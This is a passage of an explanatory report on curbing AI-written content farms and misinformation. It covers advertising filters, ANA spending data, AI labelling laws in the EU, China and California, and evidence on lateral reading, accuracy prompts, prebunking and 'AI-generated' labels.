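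With an inclusion list, an advertiser's software bids only on approved sites, so a new content farm earns nothing from that advertiser. Honest small publishers also earn nothing from it until someone approves them, and a trusted publication stays on the list even if a content farm buys it.

A pre-bid filter checks each advertising space in the fraction of a second before the bid. The exchange sends the page's address, and the filter looks up a score based on features such as the number of advertisements or the source of the visitors. The advertiser also has to decide whether to bid on pages without a score. If the software bids on them, advertisements can still appear on pages that haven't been assessed, as they can with an exclusion list.

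Advertisers can buy through open marketplaces, where anyone can buy, or private ones, where selected buyers deal with selected sites. According to the law firm Reed Smith, 59 per cent of the spending in a 2023 study went to open marketplaces, which typically delivered more advertisements on made-for-advertising sites.

Even a partial version of any of these measures can hurt a farm that pays for its traffic. If the farm pays 3 cents for each visitor and earns 4 cents from advertising, a 25 per cent fall in advertising prices wipes out its profit. A farm that gets its visitors free from Google would still keep 3 cents a visitor. Cutting off advertising therefore works best against made-for-advertising sites that buy their audience, and worst against farms that a search engine promotes.

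### How much money still reaches these sites

The main figures come from a 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body. It tracked $123 million that 21 marketers spent on 35.5 billion advertisements. Made-for-advertising sites received 15 per cent of the money and 21 per cent of the advertisements, so an advertisement on them cost about a third less than one elsewhere.

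| Period | Share of spending on made-for-advertising sites | Share of spending on advertisements that met the association's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 15% | 36% |
| first quarter of 2025 | – | 41% |
| second quarter of 2025 | about 0.8% | – |
| third quarter of 2025 | 0.39% | 47.1% |
| second quarter of 2026 | – | 45.1% |

The 0.8 per cent figure is inferred from ANA (2025), which reported that the share had halved to 0.39 per cent in a single quarter. Over the same period, advertisers moved towards private marketplaces, which accounted for nearly 88 per cent of spending by the second quarter of 2025 (ANA, 2025).

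The fall is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates the change in the whole market, because companies that join a programme to monitor wasted advertising are likely to be more careful than others. The last column is also not a consistent series. Fiducia (2026) described 45.1 per cent as a new high, although the association had announced 47.1 per cent three quarters earlier, so the method or the group of companies must have changed.

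Even a small share of advertising spending can support many content farms. If advertisers spent $100 billion in this way and 0.39 per cent went to made-for-advertising sites, those sites would receive $390 million. A content farm with fewer advertisements on each page may fall outside the definition of a made-for-advertising site, in which case the figure excludes its income.

Much of the evidence comes from businesses with something to sell. According to HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*, the association produces its figures jointly with TAG TrustNet and Fiducia, which provide transparency services to the industry. Such companies, like DoubleVerify and NewsGuard, which sell filters and lists, gain when the problem looks serious, but also when their customers' results look good. Independent measurements would therefore be useful, but outsiders would need data that these companies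 hold.

### Why intermediaries may be slow to act

Most companies between the advertiser and the site earn a fee on every sale. In the 2023 study, such fees made up 29 per cent of the advertiser's spending. At that rate, if advertisers pay $1 per thousand for 100 million advertisements on a farm, they spend $100,000 and the intermediaries keep $29,000. The intermediaries lose that income if they ban the farm and the advertisers spend the money elsewhere. Checking sites also costs money, and banning an honest publisher may lead to a dispute.

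Advertisers' own targets can make this worse. A marketing department may want the lowest price per advertisement or the highest share of advertisements that stay visible on the screen, and made-for-advertising sites do well on both measures. The agency that buys space on these sites then looks efficient, even if the advertisements persuade nobody.

An exchange has less incentive to ignore content farms if advertisers would spend the same budget on other sites through that exchange, because it would still collect its fee. Large customers can also threaten to leave. The shift since 2023 suggests that intermediaries respond once advertisers measure where their money goes. Small advertisers have much less influence because they rarely have the staff or data to check.

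### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest labelling rule for text. Article 50 sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems or offer them under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. Under Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it.

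The second duty has a major exemption. A publisher doesn't have to label a text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Both conditions must be met. A newspaper doesn't have to label a machine-written article that its editor has checked. An anonymous site that publishes automatically meets neither condition. Le Fil IA says that nobody reads its summaries before publication, so it has to label those that concern matters of public interest.

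The exemption makes some sense because it gives readers somebody to hold responsible. But a farm can hire one editor to approve hundreds of articles a day and claim to have reviewed them. Checking articles properly costs far more than generating them, and a farm can claim to have done it without proof until an authority asks for some. The well-known French publishers that Google penalised in November could probably name an editor too. A missing label may therefore mean that a person wrote the article, that a person approved it, or that the publisher is breaking the law.

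The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, so this part of the law is only days old. Publishers had no such delay. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, lists August as the start date for labelling public-interest text.

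The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June to explain how companies can comply, with one part for providers and another for deployers. Slaughter and May explain that it marks each measure as mandatory, recommended or optional for signatories. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply. Ropes & Gray put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and warn that authorities in different countries may interpret the rules differently.

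The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. It therefore applies to a farm in Vietnam that publishes for French readers, but an authority can't fine an owner it can't identify. Advertising payments are a better way to find the owner than the articles are, because an advertising company has to send the farm's share to somebody. An authority could ask a company such as Google who receives the money, though owners can hide behind shell companies. Influence operations that carry no advertising have no such payments to trace.

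### China's labelling measures

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and involve the platforms much more directly. Companies that offer AI services must add a visible label to text their systems write, for example at its beginning or end. They must also put a hidden label in the metadata (the information stored with a file) to identify the content as synthetic and name the service that made it.

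Platforms that distribute content must then look for these labels:

1. If the metadata identify the content as machine-made, the platform tells readers so.
2. If the metadata do not, but the user declares that a machine made it, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic.
3. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be synthetic.

In China, users who publish AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask an AI service for text without a visible label, but the service must explain the user's duty to add one and keep a record for at least six months. Chinese authorities can use these records to trace domestic propagandists, but the records also reduce everyone else's privacy.

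Metadata offer little help with articles, because copying text from a chatbot into a web page leaves the metadata behind. The third step then depends on detectors and repeats their errors. The rules apply to an anonymous foreign content farm mainly when it publishes through a Chinese platform, which can label or remove its articles. The Chinese state can also block a foreign website. Neither measure protects readers outside China from a Chinese operation that uses foreign platforms.

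### American state laws

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a free detection tool and put hidden marks in the images, audio and video their systems make. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't require a mark or label on machine-written articles. An amendment delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 and requires large platforms to show such marks from 2027.

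A California law in force since July 2019 applies to written messages. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account, which could describe a fake commenter but is a poor fit for a website whose human owner publishes machine-written articles. Many states also regulate deepfakes in elections, but most of these laws concern pictures, sound or video.

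| Law | Who has duties | Machine-written articles | An anonymous foreign farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | covered, with an exemption for reviewed text | bound if people in the EU use the output, but hard to identify |
| China, 2025 measures | AI services, platforms and users | covered | platforms can label or remove its articles |
| California, AI Transparency Act | large AI providers, later also platforms | not covered | no duty to label its articles |
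| California, bot law | people who use bots to deceive | mostly outside the definition | bound if it deceives Californians with bots, but hard to identify |

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what others publish, so a state can't easily hold Facebook responsible for a content farm's false story.

### The free-speech objection

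A law that requires a label forces the writer to say something, and the US Constitution restricts such laws. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because authors may have good reasons to conceal their identity. A dissident who uses a language model to write better English might object to a label for similar reasons. The authorities would also have to decide how much editing by a model makes a text machine-written. Without a reliable test, they could enforce the law selectively against their critics.

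In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election material after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The judge considered the law's required labels on parody a form of compelled speech.

Defenders of labelling can reply that a label bans nothing and gives readers information they would want. A 1985 Supreme Court decision also allows American states to require plain factual disclosures in advertising, but it concerned a business describing its own services, and banner ads beside an article do not make the article an advertisement. Their case is stronger for rules that bind AI companies instead of writers, and for the European rule, which lets publishers avoid the label by taking responsibility for the text.

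The objection is much weaker against laws on commercial deception. A state can act against a company that invents a doctor to sell a treatment without knowing who or what wrote the article. The American constitution restricts the government but leaves Google and advertisers free to refuse a site their traffic or money. They can still treat honest publishers unfairly, and a small site that loses most of its visitors to a mistaken spam penalty may have few ways to challenge it.

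## Training and prompting readers to check what they read

Search rules, advertising lists and labelling laws all let through some false articles, which readers then have to judge for themselves. Researchers have tested four main ways to help them: lessons in lateral reading, short lists of tips, reminders to think about accuracy, and prebunking, which warns people about a manipulation technique before they come across it.

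| Method | What it asks of the reader | Latest effect found in the main trials | Test outside a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| lessons | hours of teaching, then a search for each doubtful source | after four months | in classrooms |
| tips | a few minutes of reading | after about three weeks | browsing records, which showed no change |
| accuracy prompts | a few seconds | during more than a week of daily reminders | on Twitter |
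| prebunking videos | about 90 seconds | within 24 hours | on YouTube |

The best measure of success is discernment, the difference between how much people believe (or share) true items and false ones. Measuring only belief in false items is not enough, because that belief can also fall when people start to doubt everything.

### Lessons in lateral reading

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary teachers could teach students the fact-checkers' habit of leaving a site to look it up elsewhere. In spring 2019, 271 students in Lincoln, Nebraska, had six lessons of about 50 minutes each in a required government course, while 228 others took the usual course. According to Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025), the lessons taught students to ask who was behind a claim, whether that source had a conflict of interest and what expertise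 it had.

Students answered the same questions before and after the lessons, but about different material, such as an anonymous photograph and a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that students who took the lessons doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points. The final test came at the end of the semester, so it does not show whether they kept the habit. Andrews calls the trial randomised, but the paper's abstract describes a matched comparison, which leaves more room for differences between the groups.

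A lesson plan by Wineburg and colleagues shows why the researchers distrust appearances. The teacher first judges two sources without leaving the page. The Against Malaria Foundation's website has a plain design, a .com address and red donation buttons. The physician Joseph Mercola's Twitter account has a medical title and more than 280,000 followers. The students then look up both. According to the plan, they should find that an American charity evaluator rates the foundation as highly cost-effective, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned Mercola three times about illegal claims for his products. The search should therefore increase their trust in the foundation and reduce their trust in Mercola.

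Readers who stay on a site can also fail to learn who pays for it. Education Week (2023) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, a non-profit group backed by food companies. Its website does not mention that Mars left the group because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies".

### Checking one news site

Suppose a reader sees a story on DCWeekly, the Russian operation's fake American news site, claiming that President Zelenskyy bought luxury yachts.

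1. The reader notes the site's name and the main claim, then opens a new tab without finishing the article.
2. A search for the site's name should show who runs it. Since December 2023, it should lead to the findings of the BBC and Clemson University. Before then, the reader would probably have found little independent information about this supposed Washington publication, which is a reason for doubt but not proof.
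3. The reader looks up the article's author. DCWeekly's journalists did not exist, so a search should find no career elsewhere.
4. The reader searches for the claim. Major news outlets would probably cover such a purchase if they could confirm it. Posts by members of Congress do not count as confirmation if they lead back to the same article.
5. If nobody independent confirms the story, the reader neither believes nor shares it.

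The reader could have made this decision before the site was exposed, no matter how well the article was written. Better language models therefore weaken this method less than they weaken looking for odd sentences. Readers must still use some judgement about the search results. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, cite research in which people who knew little about current events searched for a claim and found "evidence" on poor sites. This is most likely when an invented story is obscure, because few reliable pages discuss it.

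### Whether the lessons last

Canada's CTRL-F programme teaches pupils to investigate a source, check the claim and trace information to its original context. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 pupils who took the programme and compared some of them with a group taught by the same teacher. Canadian Teacher Magazine's *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation* reports that pupils left the page to check it 11 per cent of the time before the course and 59 per cent afterwards.

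A single short lesson seems to achieve much less. Nygren and Efimova followed 459 students at a Swedish upper secondary school, some of whom had spent about half an hour on a fact-checking exercise. Three months later, these students were not significantly better at judging news and did not use checking tools more often. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

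The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from Bihar, one of India's least developed states. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a sustained classroom programme with more than 13,500 adolescents in 583 villages. The students became better at telling true health information from false, and the effect was still present four months later. They also became better at judging political claims, which the lessons had not covered, and their parents became better at telling true information from false.

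*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 71 per cent of untrained people. But the predicted effect in a new study ranges from −0.34 to 1.44, so some programmes may have no effect or even make people worse at assessing sources.

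Across all the methods, training improved people's search behaviour more than their judgements of credibility, with effect sizes of 0.51 and 0.29, so a pupil may learn to open a new tab without learning which result to believe. The effect of lateral reading courses grew by about 0.10 for each extra 100 minutes, although longer courses may also have been better funded and differed in other ways.

### Short tips

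Few adults will take a course, so in April 2017 Facebook placed short tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines with shocking claims. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* tested ten of these tips in the United States and six similar ones in India.

Among Americans, the share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32 to 24 per cent (7 points before rounding). For mainstream headlines it fell from 57 to 55 per cent. The tips therefore improved discernment by 26.5 per cent relative to people who had not seen them. About three weeks later, roughly a third of that gain remained.

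The tips also improved discernment at first in a highly educated online sample in India, by 17.5 per cent, but the researchers could no longer detect an effect in the second survey. In a largely rural area of northern India, they found no effect. The lessons in Bihar suggest that people in poorer areas can learn these skills if they get more than a list of tips.

The researchers also had records of the websites some of the American participants visited, and found no measurable change in visits to false news, mainstream news or fact-checking sites. This group was smaller, so they could have missed a modest change, but the better survey answers are not evidence that people started checking what they read.

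### Reminders about accuracy

If people share false stories because they are not thinking about accuracy, a reminder should help even if it teaches them nothing. In the most common version of the reminder, people first judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate. The researchers who proposed this explanation pooled all 20 of their own experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. Reminders reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10 per cent and did not significantly change their intention to share true ones.

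The reminders widened the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones from 0.053 to 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a 72 per cent rise in discernment, but people were still almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones.

Researchers had disagreed about whether the reminders work for American conservatives, so the two sides ran a joint analysis. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* covered 21 studies and found that the reminders improved sharing decisions among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis. But the effect differed by party for reminders that used a single headline.

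Tests on real platforms show smaller benefits. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, by Lin, Garro and colleagues, reports a test in which Twitter users saw three advertisements a day for more than a week reminding them about accuracy. Among active users who had previously shared misinformation, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 per cent. If 200 in 1,000 such users would otherwise have shared some, the reminders would have stopped about 7 to 13 of them. The effect is small, but it was among people who spread such material, and advertisements can reach many of them cheaply.

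### Prebunking

Prebunking, which is modelled on vaccination, involves warning people that someone may try to manipulate them, then showing them a harmless example and explaining the trick. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique, such as emotional language or scapegoating. The video on false dichotomies explains how a speaker can pretend there are only two options. For example, a politician might claim that a country must choose between better schools and safer streets.

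In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, the videos made people better at recognising the techniques and, in most cases, at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The team then ran two videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used, and they did about 5 per cent better than similar users who had not seen a video.

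That result falls just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Each view cost only about 5 cents, so if the improvement was 5 percentage points, each additional correct answer cost about a dollar. But every test headline on YouTube contained a manipulation technique, so viewers who had become suspicious of all headlines could also have scored better.

Recognising manipulation is also different from recognising falsehood. The manipulative posts in the experiments were not always false. The French content farms' claim about banknotes could be written in a calm, factual tone, and a viewer trained to notice emotional language would then have no reason to doubt it.

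Researchers still disagree about whether prebunking improves discernment. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a re-analysis that questioned the method, based on eight studies, and a rebuttal based on 33. The rebuttal, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), found that across 37,025 participants, prebunking improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without changing their general readiness to call news unreliable. Two of the rebuttal's authors had also helped develop the videos. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that a well-known prebunking game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones. The Swedish school trial found no lasting benefit from the same game.

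### AI assistants and "AI-generated" labels

An AI assistant with access to the web can do much of a lateral reader's work in seconds. The chatbot tested on conspiracy theories weakened belief only in the false ones, which suggests that such help can improve discernment. But like human searchers, assistants struggle when few reliable pages exist, and a reader who accepts the answer without opening its sources may not notice. To test this fairly, researchers could let some people use an assistant on a mixture of true and false news, then test them again without it, in case they come to depend on it as the Turkish students did in mathematics.

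Labels take even less effort for readers to use. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them. The label had these effects whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. Earlier experiments with 4,034 Americans had also found that people trusted headlines, including true ones, less when they believed an AI had written them.

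Labeling headlines "AI-generated" had about a third as large an effect as labeling them "False", according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*. Altay and Gilardi's explanation is that readers assumed a machine had done all the work without human supervision. A more precise label might therefore do less damage to a newspaper whose editors check machine-written drafts.

A labelling law can put honest publishers at a disadvantage, because readers trust a labelled article less even when it is accurate, and a content farm can avoid that loss of trust by illegally leaving the label off.

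### When readers start to doubt everything

People normally believe what others tell them. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* cites experiments in which making people suspicious of a speaker helped them recognise false messages but made them worse at recognising true ones. Training about fake news can have the same effect.

Suppose people believe 60 per cent of true headlines and 30 per cent of false ones, but only 50 and 20 per cent after a warning about fake news.

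| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the warning | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| after the warning | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The organisers could truthfully say that belief in false news had fallen by a third, even though people were no better at telling true news from false.

In experiments in 2022, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw realistic Facebook posts containing fact checks, media-literacy tips or news about misinformation. In the United States, posts that warned about misinformation without saying how common it was lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points on a four-point scale and belief in true claims by 0.13 points. Most of the other posts also increased doubt about true claims in the United States or Poland, but none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Only fact checks shown to Americans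 clearly improved participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones.

The researchers wrote alternative versions to avoid this side effect, such as tips about political bias instead of falsehood, but these did no better. In the United States, where they asked again a week later, both the benefits and the extra doubt had gone.

Even an increase in discernment does not guarantee fewer mistakes, because most news is true. The change in mistakes depends on f, the share of items that are false:

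mistakes avoided per item = f × fall in belief in false items − (1 − f) × fall in belief in true items

Facebook's tips lowered belief in false headlines by 7 points and in mainstream ones by 2. If the same changes applied to 1,000 news items, 40 of them false, a reader would believe about 3 fewer false items but doubt about 19 more true ones. The tips reduce total mistakes only if more than 22 per cent of the items are false. Few people see that much false news, but some heavy visitors to unreliable sites may, so it makes sense to aim the tips at them.

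The calculation counts every mistake equally, although believing in a fake cancer cure is much worse than doubting a true report about a film. With 40 false items in 1,000, the tips would still do more good than harm if believing a false item were at least seven times as bad as doubting a true one. But doubt can also be dangerous, and *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that tips made American adults more sceptical of accurate as well as inaccurate cancer news.

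Readers can become more doubtful of false news without also becoming more doubtful of true news. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* describes a Hungarian trial in which people believed false political news less four weeks later but believed real news just as much. Tips and warnings mostly give readers reasons for doubt. Lateral reading has an advantage because looking up a source can also give them a reason to trust it, as with the malaria charity.

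### Who should do the checking

Critics object that these programmes make readers responsible for a problem that platforms helped to create. Publishers used to employ people to check material before it appeared, but most online content is published without that check. Fendt and colleagues note that the burden of checking has moved to users, who may not realise it. The platforms also have an interest in the training. Facebook produced the tips, Google's charitable arm funded the Nebraska trial, and Google's Jigsaw unit helped make the videos. At 5 cents a view, the YouTube campaign cost about $48,000, far less than a large company might lose by changing what its feed recommends.

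Checking also takes time. A reader who spends a minute on each of 60 unfamiliar headlines a day does an hour of unpaid work. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* suggests that changing readers' incentives, or where they see news, may achieve more than teaching them to recognise falsehoods, because people are already fairly good at recognising false news when asked.

Joel Breakstone, one of the researchers behind the Nebraska lessons, replies that misinformation is a matter for platforms but "an educational issue as well". The lessons also teach students to ignore most doubtful material instead of checking it all. This resembles Constantin's "default to null", except that students set a text aside because they don't know its source, not because they don't understand it.

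The objection is sound when a company offers training in place of better recommendations. Google can remove a content farm from Discover for all its users, including those who would never watch a training video about false dichotomies. But after promising a fix, Google took a year to act against some large French sites, and a platform's spam rules are unlikely to catch an invented columnist in a real newspaper. Readers who know how to look up an author have some protection in both cases.
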